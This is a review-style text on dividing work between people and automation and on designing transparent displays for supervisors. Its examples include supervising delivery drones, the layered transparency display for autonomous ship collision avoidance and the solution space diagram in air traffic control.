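The National Research Council also proposed limiting the automation of decisions according to how uncertain their results are. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer can do it. An instruction to a pilot is riskier because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may get it wrong, so the Council wanted such decisions kept at lower levels of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

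### The substitution objection

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA is a nickname for the Fitts list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) Dekker and Woods reject the way lists, levels and stages all treat a job as a set of parts that a machine can take over one at a time. Critics use the term *substitution myth* for the belief that a machine can replace one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged.

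Feigh and Pritchett give an example from airliners. When air traffic control changes a flight's route, the automatic flight system will fly the new one, but the crew first has to program it, often while answering the controller and looking for the right charts. Automating the steering added data entry for the crew at a busy moment, which one could not have predicted by comparing how well pilots and computers steer.

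Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than "who does what".

Function allocation is hard to give up because somebody still has to decide what the software will do. De Winter and Dodou report Lintern's argument that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose giving it up. They add that theories about cooperation between people and machines are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. This seems right, since a programmer can't implement "get along together", even though it is a good aim.

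Their defence of the Fitts list is less convincing. They treat it as a scientific theory that describes which functions people have already automated, not as a guide to engineering decisions. But Dekker and Woods object to it as a design method, so an accurate description of past decisions doesn't answer them. The list's accuracy is also unsurprising, since it was drawn partly from existing practice. The Fitts report observed that machines excel at the kinds of things society had already turned over to them.

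The disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose model is a standard tool for allocating functions, also start from the premise that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The objection does defeat one common shortcut, which is to list all the functions, cross off the ones the machine performs, and give the person what remains. Such a list would omit "check the machine's route," because that task did not exist until a machine started planning routes. Designers still have to divide the functions, but they also have to work out which new tasks the division creates. Many of those tasks depend on seeing what the machine is doing.

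### Dividing the work creates more work

Feigh and Pritchett's account of good function allocation distinguishes *taskwork*, the work needed to reach the goal, from *teamwork*, the work of coordinating whoever does it. Each way of dividing the same taskwork creates its own teamwork, which includes communicating, waiting for each other and operating the automation. An assessment of a division should therefore count these added functions, which the original job description left out.

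They do not think any one allocation is best for every situation. Instead they set out five requirements that all allocations should meet:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives. Designers often break this rule by automating whatever the technology permits and leaving the rest to people. The leftovers tend to be monitoring, which people do badly, and unusual situations, in which they most need help.
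2. Each can perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions. A reasonable average workload can hide short spikes in which everything happens at once, as with the airliner's new route.
3. The division requires only a reasonable amount of teamwork. People can usually tell when a colleague is too busy to interrupt. Automation historically could not, and it often demands attention at the wrong time.
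4. The division suits the dynamics of the work. Suppose a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. A change in speed alters the pitch, so the pilot has to correct for something the throttle did.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before they have built technology that is expensive to change. In nuclear power, US regulators review this step in its own right.

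Feigh and Pritchett also separate *authority*, which means carrying out a function, from *responsibility*, which means answering for the result. Automation can have authority, but responsibility usually stays with a person because a machine cannot be held to account. That person has to oversee the machine, even if oversight is not in their job description. If the interface gives them no way to judge the machine's work, they will often trust it too much or too little.

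Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed the available methods in 2019 and also looked beyond the Fitts list and the levels of automation. They wanted designers to examine how a team of people and machines performs in unexpected conditions as well as routine ones, and to compare several ways of dividing the work. According to *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), they concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring a "trade-space", a range of options that each give up one thing to gain another. For example, a division that saves an operator an hour of routine work may also take away the practice the operator needs to do that work in an emergency.

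The roboticist Matthew Johnson and his colleagues developed *interdependence analysis*, a method that links the division of work more directly to the interface. The designer breaks a job into small steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For each step, the designer notes who could do it alone, who could do it but not reliably, who would need help and who could give that help.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to turn a valve while a person watches through its camera. Only the robot can grasp the valve, and it misses one time in five, but the person can see when its hand is in the wrong place. An ordinary allocation would just assign grasping to the robot. In an interdependence analysis, the designer also records that the person could make the grasp more reliable, then works out what the two would have to exchange for the person to help in time.

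The result is a set of requirements of three kinds:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's situation and knowledge. The person needs to see where the robot's hand is, and where the robot has located the valve.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. The robot might display the grasp before attempting it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does. The person might drag the target to the right spot, or stop the arm.

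Agent transparency covers observability and predictability. Directability depends on the controls, which are easy to overlook in a discussion of displays. Showing operators a bad grasp is of little use if they cannot correct it.

The method is appealing because it includes help in the design even where the human or the machine could do the whole job alone. But there is little evidence for it. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found none that tested Johnson's model.

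### From the division to the display

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a chain from functions to tasks to information needs. Adding the display at the end makes four steps. A car that helps with parking is a simple example.

1. **Division of functions.** The car steers into the space, and the driver works the accelerator and brake.
2. **Tasks.** The driver has to control the speed. Because the driver no longer chooses the path, there is also a new task, which is to judge whether the car's path is clear.
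3. **Information needs.** To judge this, the driver has to know where the car is about to go and what is in the way.
4. **Display content.** A line showing the planned path, drawn over the picture from the rear camera, covers both.

If the car also brakes for itself, the driver's task becomes checking that it has detected the obstacles, and showing the planned path is no longer enough. A child's bicycle may be plainly visible in the camera picture without the car having detected it, so the display must also mark the objects the car has detected. The car park, driver and camera are unchanged, so this new requirement comes only from the change in how functions are divided.

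Designers can also run the steps in reverse to check an existing display. Any item that serves none of the operator's tasks is a candidate for removal, and any task that no item supports needs information the display lacks. A display built from a general list of "transparent" information could have both problems.

The steps do not automatically produce a design. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest using the stages of information processing as a starting point for deciding what to disclose. A display would then show what the agent has detected, how it has interpreted that information and what it plans to do. They add that researchers still need to investigate how suitable this approach is for setting transparency requirements.

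### Where the chain can break

The most serious problem is that people's formal roles can differ from what they actually do. An emergency alert that suggests an action is formally a modest form of automation, because the pilot still decides. But Feigh and Pritchett cite reports from pilots suggesting that in practice the alert may pressure them into complying, since they don't have time to do all the thinking themselves. The opposite happens when an operator constantly overrides a highly automated system and does the job by hand. A designer who relied on the formal roles would give the pilot arguments there is no time to consider, and would not give the operator the information needed for manual work.

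Workload, interruptions and timing are also hard to predict from a diagram of who does what. Feigh and Pritchett expect many problems to appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operation. Designers therefore need to watch people use the system before they can be confident their list of tasks is right.

The list can also be incomplete. A designer who considers only normal operation will leave out the task of taking over after a failure, along with the recent history that Fitts's group thought a controller would need. The designer can just as easily miss the task of supervising work when the operator is responsible for the result. If the division of work shifts during use, a single list will be wrong part of the time.

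The four steps also give no guidance about the form of the information or where it should appear on the screen.

The steps may produce more information than anyone can read in the time available. Designers can then rank the items and drop the least important, but sometimes the problem is how the functions were divided. Feigh and Pritchett discuss operators left with functions so unrelated that they can't gather information efficiently or work towards a clear goal. In their view, a better interface can partly make up for this, but the cause is a team design that doesn't give the operator a coherent role.

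### A hypothetical example: one person and 12 drones

Suppose one person looks after 12 delivery drones, and each drone needs a new route every 10 minutes on average because of weather, closed airspace or a blocked landing spot. That makes 72 reroutes an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The times in the table are also assumptions, chosen to make the differences easy to see.

| Division | Level (1–10) | What the person does for each reroute | Time per reroute | Total per hour |
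|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 1 | Plans the new route | 40 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Machine proposes | 5 | Approves or rejects a route | 15 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Machine acts unless vetoed | 6 | Glances at the route and may stop it | 5 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Machine acts and reports | 7 | Nothing, unless something looks wrong | None | None |

**Human decides.** Planning takes up 80% of the person's time, which sounds manageable until requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and every decision takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the person starts on a request:

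wait = (u × s) ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the fraction of time the person is busy and s is the time each decision takes. With u = 0.8 and s = 40 seconds, the average wait is 80 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time.

The person therefore has to choose which drone to deal with next and plan its route. To choose, they need a list of the waiting drones with the time each has left before it reaches the problem. To plan, they need a map showing the drone's position, destination and remaining range, along with the obstruction, any closed airspace and the other drones nearby. The display doesn't have to explain a choice of route, because the machine hasn't made one. It does have to show which of the information supplied by the machine is old or doubtful.

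When the **machine proposes** a route, the person takes 15 seconds per decision, and the average wait drops to about three seconds. The person's main task is now to catch bad routes. If one proposal in 20 is bad, the person must find three or four bad ones among 72 an hour, most of which look alike.

To check the new route, the person needs to see at least the old and new routes, the reason for the change, the expected arrival time and battery reserve, and any assumption they might know to be false, such as that a particular landing spot is clear. A map showing only the new route and an "approve" button would let them agree to the change without being able to check it. They also need a way to reject or edit the route.

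An approval display can omit most of the detail on the planning map, because it is useful only if checking a route is much quicker than planning one. An operator who has to work through all of that detail is planning the route again, and if the check takes 40 seconds, the machine has saved no time.

**The machine acts unless vetoed.** Suppose the machine waits 20 seconds and then flies the new route unless the person objects. Silence then counts as consent, even if the person was looking at another drone. At this rate of requests, there is a 33% chance that another reroute will come up during any 20-second countdown.

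The operator must pick out the few routes that deserve a veto before time runs out. At minimum, the display needs to show the time left for each pending route, present the route and its main consequence so that the operator can read them in five seconds, and mark the cases where the machine's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious. The operator would not read a paragraph of reasoning. A button that pauses the countdown would let the operator examine a difficult case properly.

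The operator also has to know what will happen after a veto. The drone might hover and use up its battery, or carry on towards the obstruction, and a mediocre new route could be safer than either. This division also has a weakness that the display can't remove, because the marks depend on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the machine assigns low uncertainty to a bad route, the operator gives it the same five-second glance as a good one.

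**The machine acts and reports.** The person now receives 72 reports an hour and doesn't need any of them to make a routine decision. They still have to notice when the machine is going wrong, take over if it fails and answer for the results.

To notice trouble, the operator needs to see patterns across the fleet. The normal rate is 12 reroutes every 10 minutes, so a jump to 30 could mean a storm or a faulty sensor. One drone that has changed route five times in 10 minutes may be circling an obstacle that the planner can't get round. An operator who reads the reports one by one could miss these patterns, because each reroute looks like a solved problem. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 masked a failing engine in much the same way.

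The minimum display is a map of the fleet with the current rate of reroutes beside the normal rate, and a warning for any drone that is low on battery or keeps changing course. Individual reports can stay hidden until the operator asks for them. This display shows less about any single route than the approval screen does but more about the whole fleet, so ranking the two as "high" and "low" transparency makes little sense.

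Taking over is harder to support. If the planner fails when all 12 drones need new routes, the person will take eight minutes to plan them at 40 seconds each, or longer if they are out of practice. They will need the full planning map from the division in which the human decides, and an indication of which drones can't wait that long. The designers have to build that map even though the person will hardly ever use it. If some drones can't wait, no display will solve the problem, and those drones will need a safe way to land or hold position without help.

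## How is a transparent display built for one domain? The case of ship collision avoidance

Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam, Salman Nazir and Øystein Engelhardtsen developed a transparent display for a system that steers a ship clear of other ships by itself, starting from the tasks involved. They observed and interviewed navigators, used the results to design the display, and tested it in an experiment. They published the work in parts in 2023 and 2024, and van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, brings the parts together.

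On a conventional ship, a navigator uses radar, electronic charts and the radio signals that ships broadcast about themselves to judge the risk of collision, and then changes course or speed. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider a ship whose software does this, while a supervisor in an onshore control centre monitors it and takes over when necessary. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* calls this remote supervision, as opposed to remote control, where the operator steers the ship in real time.

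### Who gives way, and by how much

Ships follow an international convention known as the COLREGs to avoid collisions. When two ships' paths cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side is normally the *give-way* vessel and must keep clear. The other is the *stand-on* vessel and should hold its course and speed so the first can predict where it will be. A ship that overtakes another gives way to it. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard, so neither is the stand-on vessel.

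Navigators measure danger by the *closest point of approach* (CPA), the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other on their predicted paths. Suppose your ship is heading north at 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour). A second ship, 4 nautical miles north and 4 miles east of you, is heading west at the same speed. Both will reach the same spot in 20 minutes, so the distance at the CPA is zero. The other ship is on your starboard side, so you have to give way. If you turn 12 degrees to starboard now, you will pass about 0.6 miles from it at the closest point, and if you turn 30 degrees, about 1.5 miles. In both cases you will pass behind it.

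Both turns are in a sensible direction, but a cautious supervisor might accept only the second. The convention doesn't settle whether the first is acceptable. According to *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025), the convention's drafters deliberately made the rules flexible, using terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship", and engineers still struggle to turn these into testable criteria. A collision avoidance system has to put numbers on these terms anyway, so its supervisor needs to know both the rules and how the system has applied them to the ships in front of it.

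### Finding out what a supervisor has to know

The team began with a *goal-directed task analysis*, which identifies a person's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. One of a navigator's goals is to avoid collisions. This involves deciding whether an approaching ship is dangerous, which requires information such as the ship's CPA.

The team observed 11 navigators, interviewed them on the job, and used the COLREGs as a second source. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023), a talk about the work, van de Merwe also lists procedures, case studies and traffic situations among the sources, and mentions workshops with experts to validate the result. The team first described how navigators avoid collisions today, then what changes when a system avoids collisions and the navigator supervises it.

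The second pass changed the list. A navigator and a supervisor both have to know whether a ship is dangerous, but the supervisor also has to know whether the system has detected the ship and how it has assessed the risk. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that a person can't supervise such a system adequately without insight into how it processes information.

The same technique had already been used for ordinary navigation, in an exploratory study where Sharma drew a list of information needs from interviews with seven experienced navigators. It suits existing jobs, because practitioners can describe what they look at and why. Supervising an autonomous ship barely exists as a job, so analysts studying it had to extrapolate from the bridge to the control centre. The navigators' accounts could easily omit something that matters only to a supervisor, such as how to catch up on a situation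 after an hour of looking elsewhere.

The list covers what information should be available, but not how much of it to display or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, and that showing only a few isolated items would not explain the system's behaviour.

### Putting the decision first

To break the list into parts, the team sorted it by the four-stage model, which designers more often use to decide what to automate. Van de Merwe renamed the stages for ships and gave each one a product:

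| Stage in the four-stage model | Name for ships | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Condition detection | Detected objects |
| Analysing it | Condition analysis | Risk picture |
| Selecting a decision | Action planning | Planned actions |
| Carrying out the action | Action control | Execution of the actions |

Each of the first three stages became a *transparency layer*, a set of information that designers can show or hide as a unit. The fourth stage has no layer because the system processes no information at that stage and only executes its plan.

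The model groups the information but does not rank it. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues made the system's decisions and planned action the minimum layer, followed by its analysis and then the raw inputs. This reverses the order in which the system works, from sensor data to decision.

Their reason is that a supervisor will probably first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all. A supervisor who sees a planned track that passes well clear of everything may not need to know more. If the track has an odd turn, the supervisor can go back one stage to see which ship caused it, and another to see what the sensors detected. This was a design argument rather than a finding, and van de Merwe and colleagues called working backwards in this way "a plausible means" of understanding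 the system.

The argument holds as long as a bad decision looks bad to the supervisor. If the system fails to detect a small fishing boat, it will plan a track that is sensible for the ships it has detected. The boat may still show up as an echo on the radar, but the minimum layer doesn't show which echoes the system has registered. That information is in the last layer, which the supervisor has no particular reason to open.

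Seafarers worry about this kind of failure. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Respondents said that faulty sensors, jamming and false GPS signals could make the assistant's advice wrong. One remedy would be to keep the decision-first order but have a sensor fault or an unregistered echo trigger a warning whichever layer is open.

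### Drawing the layers on a radar picture

The display overlays the layers on a radar screen, which navigators already know how to read. Each version includes everything in the previous one.

| Layer | On the radar picture | In the tables beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (minimum) | The ship's planned track, and "GW" if it intends to give way | Current and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | The most dangerous ship in red and other relevant ships in orange, with labels for the type of encounter and vessel, and a ring showing where the ship can manoeuvre | Details of the other ships, and the factors behind the choice of safe speed |
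| Raw inputs | A green circle around every object the system has identified, with a first classification | Status of the sensors |

In van de Merwe and colleagues' example, a ship is approaching head-on. The minimum layer shows that the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way. It also shows the supervisor the planned track for the next 18 minutes, drawn in three six-minute steps. At 12 knots, each step covers 1.2 nautical miles.

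The analysis layer adds the reasons. The approaching ship is red because its predicted CPA is closer than the system's minimum, and it carries the labels "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. A second ship is orange because the system has to take it into account during the turn, although it isn't on a collision course. The ring around the supervisor's own ship shows where the ship could go within the next six minutes. If the ring is open on the port side, the supervisor can see that a turn to port was physically possible and that the system must have rejected it for some other reason.

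Two licensed navigators with an average of 12 years' experience then reviewed the display in a workshop. They described aloud what they thought was happening in five traffic situations. The team asked them how the system would resolve each conflict, rather than how they would resolve it themselves. This is a sensible way to test a display, because an experienced navigator can often work out a good manoeuvre without reading the system's plan. The final version included the two navigators' corrections.

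### Building traffic to test it with

If every test situation in the display experiment were a simple crossing, participants would soon learn the answer, and the results would be of little use for judging harder cases. A navy-certified navigator therefore built 70 situations in a desktop simulator, varying them by a fixed set of criteria that included the type of encounter, which ship had to give way, traffic density, the presence of land and whether the other ship could manoeuvre freely. Half of the situations were of low complexity, with nothing to limit the ship's choice of manoeuvre. In the other half, an obstacle limited that choice, such as a buoy on the side where the ship would normally turn. Twelve of the 70 situations contained no risk of collision.

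Two other navigators checked the situations in a one-and-a-half-day workshop. For each situation, they stated whether there was a risk of collision, what type it was and what their own ship had to do. They also rated its realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales. Where their answers differed from the intended ones, the team discussed why and noted how to improve the situation. Without this check, a participant's "wrong" answer in the experiment might have been due only to an ambiguous picture.

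The situations were still simpler than real ones at sea. The ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other ship, and never had to give way to one ship while standing on for another. The team left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of running aground. Leaving out failures affects the third layer most, since sensor status is most useful when a sensor has failed.

### What 34 navigators understood

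Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, asked 34 navigators to interpret information from the collision avoidance system. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

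Greater transparency improved situation awareness and did not increase mental workload, which counts against the worry that every added layer overloads the person. However, participants took longer to understand the system's decision and planned action when the display also showed its reasoning.

Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, with one exception. Transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness (understanding), so participants with the fuller displays understood the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic. It did not cancel the effect on perceiving the situation or projecting what would come next. This pattern makes sense if the added layers mainly explain the system's reasoning.

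Some of the improvement may be nearly automatic, because a person who can see that the system has marked a ship in red will be better at naming the ship it has classified as dangerous than a person who has to guess. The result still isn't trivial, since people can miss or misunderstand information in front of them, especially on a crowded screen. But greater awareness of the system's reasoning doesn't by itself show that people supervise the system better.

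Whether the delay matters depends on its length and on the traffic. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close the gap by 0.4 nautical miles a minute. In ten extra seconds of reading, they would come about 120 metres closer, which is negligible in open water with a plan that covers 18 minutes. In a narrow harbour entrance, or with a fast boat, it could be too much. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about applying the results where time is critical.

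This finding indirectly supports the decision-first order. If reasons slow people down, it helps to let a supervisor first read a layer that leaves them out. However, the experiment did not directly compare this order with the opposite one.

### What interpretation leaves out

The participants' task was to understand what the system was doing. A supervisor in a control centre has several other tasks, and the experiment did not measure how well the display supports those.

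The supervisor first has to look at the screen. Participants in an experiment know that something is about to happen and that someone is measuring them, whereas a supervisor may have watched ships avoid each other without incident for weeks. The supervisor must then judge whether the manoeuvre is good enough, which is harder than describing it. A supervisor could explain why the system is turning 12 degrees and still fail to notice that 12 degrees is too little. Finally, the supervisor has to take control in time and do better than the machine, perhaps after months without steering a ship.

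Testing all this would require a moving simulation, long quiet periods, a system that is occasionally wrong, and a measure of whether people intervene when they should and not otherwise. Such a test would need many participants, because rare failures produce few data points for each one. It makes sense that the team started with comprehension, which is probably necessary for good intervention but not sufficient.

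### A second study in a simulator

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, came somewhat closer to live supervision by testing their own transparency layers in simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with a standard technique in which the experimenter stops the simulation, hides the screens and asks about the situation. Van de Merwe co-authored both this study and the previous one, so the two are not fully independent.

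The two teams based their layers on different things. Van de Merwe's team sorted information by the stages of the machine's processing. Madsen's team used labels, diagrams and simulations to support the person's situation awareness, and Madsen's talk *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* shows layers that follow Endsley's three levels.

Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3, the projection of what will happen next, and Madsen names the system's projection as the most important item. Projection is the last level in Endsley's numbering, but van de Merwe's display shows the planned track in the first layer. The participants' preference and van de Merwe's display both suggest showing where the ships are going before explaining why.

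The layers did not improve awareness at every level, a weaker result than in the first experiment. The difference could come from the layers, the participants or the harder task of following a situation as it develops, and the two studies don't show which. Still, the weaker result suggests that the clear gain among the 34 navigators may not carry over to every transparent display, even within the same domain.

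Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which could be a serious problem or no problem at all. Madsen's talk lists refraining from intervention "when necessary" among its main points, and a supervisor who leaves a sound manoeuvre alone is doing the job properly. But a supervisor who has stopped thinking would also leave it alone, so an experimenter can tell the two apart only when the system makes a mistake.

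The seafarers in the 2026 survey worried about the second possibility, and some expected junior officers to stop judging traffic for themselves. Yet respondents mostly disagreed with the statement that the assistant had changed what they intended to do (median 2 out of 5). This is weak evidence that people resist bad advice. Jirak and colleagues gave the assistant only correct decisions, and respondents' own assessments generally agreed with the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds.

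### Giving one reason instead of all of them

If reasons improve understanding but take time to read, a display could show fewer of them. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built on both earlier projects and tried *contrastive explanations*, which give the reason the system chose one manoeuvre rather than another.

The system considers many combinations of course and speed. It gives each one penalties for collision risk, for breaking the COLREGs, for departing from the planned course or speed and for changing the previously chosen manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software compares it with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down. It finds the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage and translates it into terms navigators use, such as the distance at the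 CPA or the number of a COLREGs rule.

With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Slow down (alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Departure from planned course | 3 | 0 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **8** |

Turning has its biggest advantage in collision risk, so the display would explain that it leaves more distance between the ships. A navigator can read that in a second or two. But the method considers only costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better, so the explanation would argue only for the system's choice and omit that turning takes the ship further off its course. In the team's interface, a table of courses and speeds partly makes up for this, because a careful reader can work out the detour from it. Someone whose job is to catch bad manoeuvres might still prefer to see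 the best argument against each proposed manoeuvre.

Four experienced officers tried the interface on four recorded encounters and decided whether to accept each manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the video, so this was not a test of live intervention either. They found the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less sure that the information was sufficient for a decision, and their answers suggested extra workload. One officer had paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the trajectory was enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Because the study had only four participants and used a new kind of display, these findings are only suggestions for further work.

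All four accepted the manoeuvre in both encounters with a single ship. In the third encounter, where two ships were approaching head-on, three declined it. They wanted to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. Supervisors can understand a machine and still disagree with it. A better explanation would probably not have changed their minds, because the system had picked the best option it could evaluate, and it could not evaluate talking to the other ships.

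Jose and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. This fits well with decision-first layers, since the planned track can stay on the screen while the reasons stay hidden until the supervisor asks for them. But the supervisor has to know when to ask, which is a lot to expect of someone who has become passive.

### What transfers to other domains

Designers of a display for a power plant or a hospital could follow most of the same procedure. They could observe practitioners, read the rules they work under, adapt the list for supervision and sort it by the stages of the machine's processing. They could also vary their test cases by fixed criteria and have practitioners check them before the experiment. The resulting list would be different, which is why they should repeat the analysis instead of copying the ship's display.

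The ship's display is compact partly because of conditions that other domains may lack. Navigators share a set of rules that assigns each ship a role, so from two letters, "GW", they can understand both what the ship will do and much of the reason. Without such rules, the same message could take a sentence. The plan is also a line on a map, which a trained navigator can compare with the positions of the other ships. A plan to change a patient's medication can't be drawn this way. An encounter in open water also usually develops over minutes, which leaves time to open a second layer. Conditions also vary among ships. One officer in the 2026 study thought that comparing manoeuvres would be more valuable on large vessels, which respond slowly and make each choice more consequential, than on the small boat in the simulation.

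The decision-first order needs the most care, because it suits a supervisor who can judge a decision by its likely result. A plant supervisor may not be able to do this. Suppose an automated controller proposes to open a valve because a tank is nearly full. Opening the valve is correct if the level reading is correct but dangerous if the sensor has stuck, and the supervisor can't tell which is true from the proposed action alone. The display should therefore show the level reading, and an independent check on it, next to the decision.

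## What changes from one domain to another?

A stuck level sensor is easier to catch if the display also shows the flows into and out of the tank. Suppose 50 litres of water a second flow in, 30 flow out, and the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, so the level must be rising by 12 centimetres a minute. If the reading hasn't changed for five minutes, either the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong. The supervisor can work this out without knowing anything about the automated controller.

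A ship's supervisor has no such equation for an approaching ship, because that ship's officers decide its next move. Domains differ in six features that affect what a display should show. One is whether the process follows physical laws or human intentions. The others are the time available, the number of agents per person, the consequences of a wrong intervention, the operator's expertise and the displays already in use.

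### Time, numbers and the cost of stepping in

*Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency in Complex Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Scali and Macredie, 2019) argues that time pressure limits transparency because people can take in only so much information at once. When nobody is in a hurry, an agent can explain its reasons and wait for questions, which in practice makes it an adviser. In an emergency, it may keep working faster than the person can follow, so the designer has to leave information out or compress it.

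Having many things to track has a similar effect. In Scali and Macredie's example, a person steers a vehicle while a software navigator decides which points to visit. With few points, the navigator can show each point's position and the planned order. If new points arrive faster than the driver can absorb them, the navigator could show only the next point and a map of where the others are densest. The driver would need practice with both views and a clear signal when the view changes.

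Scali and Macredie wanted to test this hypothesis. With the density map, the driver can no longer notice that the navigator has left out one important point. The fleet-wide map for the supervisor of 12 drones has the same drawback.

The harm done by a wrong intervention varies by domain, and designers can easily forget it because they tend to worry about the supervisor who fails to step in. If someone wrongly rejects a spelling correction, an undo button is enough. An air traffic controller who rejects a sound instruction for one aircraft may send that aircraft into the path of another. In such a domain, the display should show the probable result of the person's alternative as well as the machine's plan.

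### Expertise and familiar displays

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles that mention oversight. In one of them, Man and colleagues studied remote ship monitoring and found that experienced operators were better at delaying unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms active. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that oversight tasks should match the operator's expertise. Expertise also affects what the display needs to show, because an expert may know which alarm to deal with first, while a novice needs the display to rank them.

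However, expertise doesn't transfer completely from a ship to a control room. Like the paper mill's operators behind glass, a navigator who moves ashore can no longer sense the process directly, so even an expert may need more information on the display.

Experts also have displays they already know how to read, which is why the ship display with transparency layers used a radar picture. Linköping University's *Explain yourself*, which describes a project on transparency in several safety-critical domains, gives another maritime example. Ship pilots use a predictor that shows where the vessel is about to go, and the RESKILL project made it more transparent by showing how different GPS filter settings change the prediction. A pilot who understands the settings can see how far to trust the predicted track, but a passenger would just see several tracks.

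A familiar display can also be a reason to leave out a new function. Operators keep their old habits when the screen looks the same, and some of those habits are wrong if the machine now behaves differently.

### Physical laws and human intentions

*Ecological interface design* suits physical processes. Vicente and Rasmussen set out the method in a 1992 paper of that name. "Ecological" refers to the relationship between people and the environment they act in. Designers start from the work rather than the agent, and describe the system at five levels: its purpose, the laws that govern it, its general functions, its equipment and its physical layout.

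For the tank, the purpose might be a steady supply of water. The law is that inflow minus outflow equals the change in volume. The functions include pumping and storing, and the equipment includes a particular pump and valve. Each level helps achieve the one above it through what designers call *means-ends links*. An operator who sees that the supply is failing can follow these links down to the valve causing the problem.

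The designer then draws the limits of the work on the screen, so that the operator can see them instead of calculating them. A display based on the SAT model shows the agent's plan and the reasons for it, while an ecological display shows which actions the situation allows, whether the operator or the agent takes them. A supervisor can therefore check the agent's plan against what the situation allows, without relying only on the agent's own explanation.

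Human intentions are harder to display. The collision rules at sea contain terms such as "good seamanship", which cannot be drawn as an exact boundary on a map. Vasanthan and colleagues add that autonomous ships may respond to a collision risk differently from human crews, which could confuse people on other ships. A display can at best show the system's assumption about what the other ship will do and flag when that ship's behaviour no longer fits it. A supervisor who has just spoken to the other ship by radio can then correct the assumption.

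### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is a mixed case. Pilots have intentions, but they normally follow the controller's instructions, so an aircraft's motion is fairly predictable for the next few minutes. Researchers at Delft University of Technology used this predictability to build an ecological display, the *solution space diagram*.

The diagram is a ring around a selected aircraft. Direction on the ring represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed, so the inner and outer edges mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. Coloured zones cover every combination of heading and speed that would bring the selected aircraft too close to another, and the controller looks for a gap between them.

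The geometry behind each zone is simple. Two aircraft at the same height are in conflict if the first one's motion relative to the second points to within an angle α of the second, where

sin α = s ÷ d

Here s is the required separation and d is the current distance between the two aircraft. Suppose s is 5 nautical miles and the aircraft are 40 miles apart, one flying north and the other west, both at 480 knots. They will reach the same point in about three and a half minutes. The angle α is 7.2 degrees. For these two paths, the northbound aircraft has to turn by twice that angle, or a little over 14 degrees, to pass at the required distance. If the controller waits until they are 20 miles apart, less than two minutes later, the smallest safe turn is 29 degrees.

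If the northbound aircraft can fly only between 430 and 500 knots, changing its speed wouldn't help, because it would have to slow to about 373 knots or accelerate to 618. Both solutions lie outside the ring, which the controller can see at a glance. If the automation recommends a 10-degree turn, the controller can see without reading any explanation that the turn is too small, because the proposed heading falls inside a forbidden zone.

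The diagram doesn't show why the automation chose one permitted heading over another. It may also use the same data as the automation. If so, a wrong position for the second aircraft would distort both the forbidden zone and the advice, and the faulty advice may look sound.

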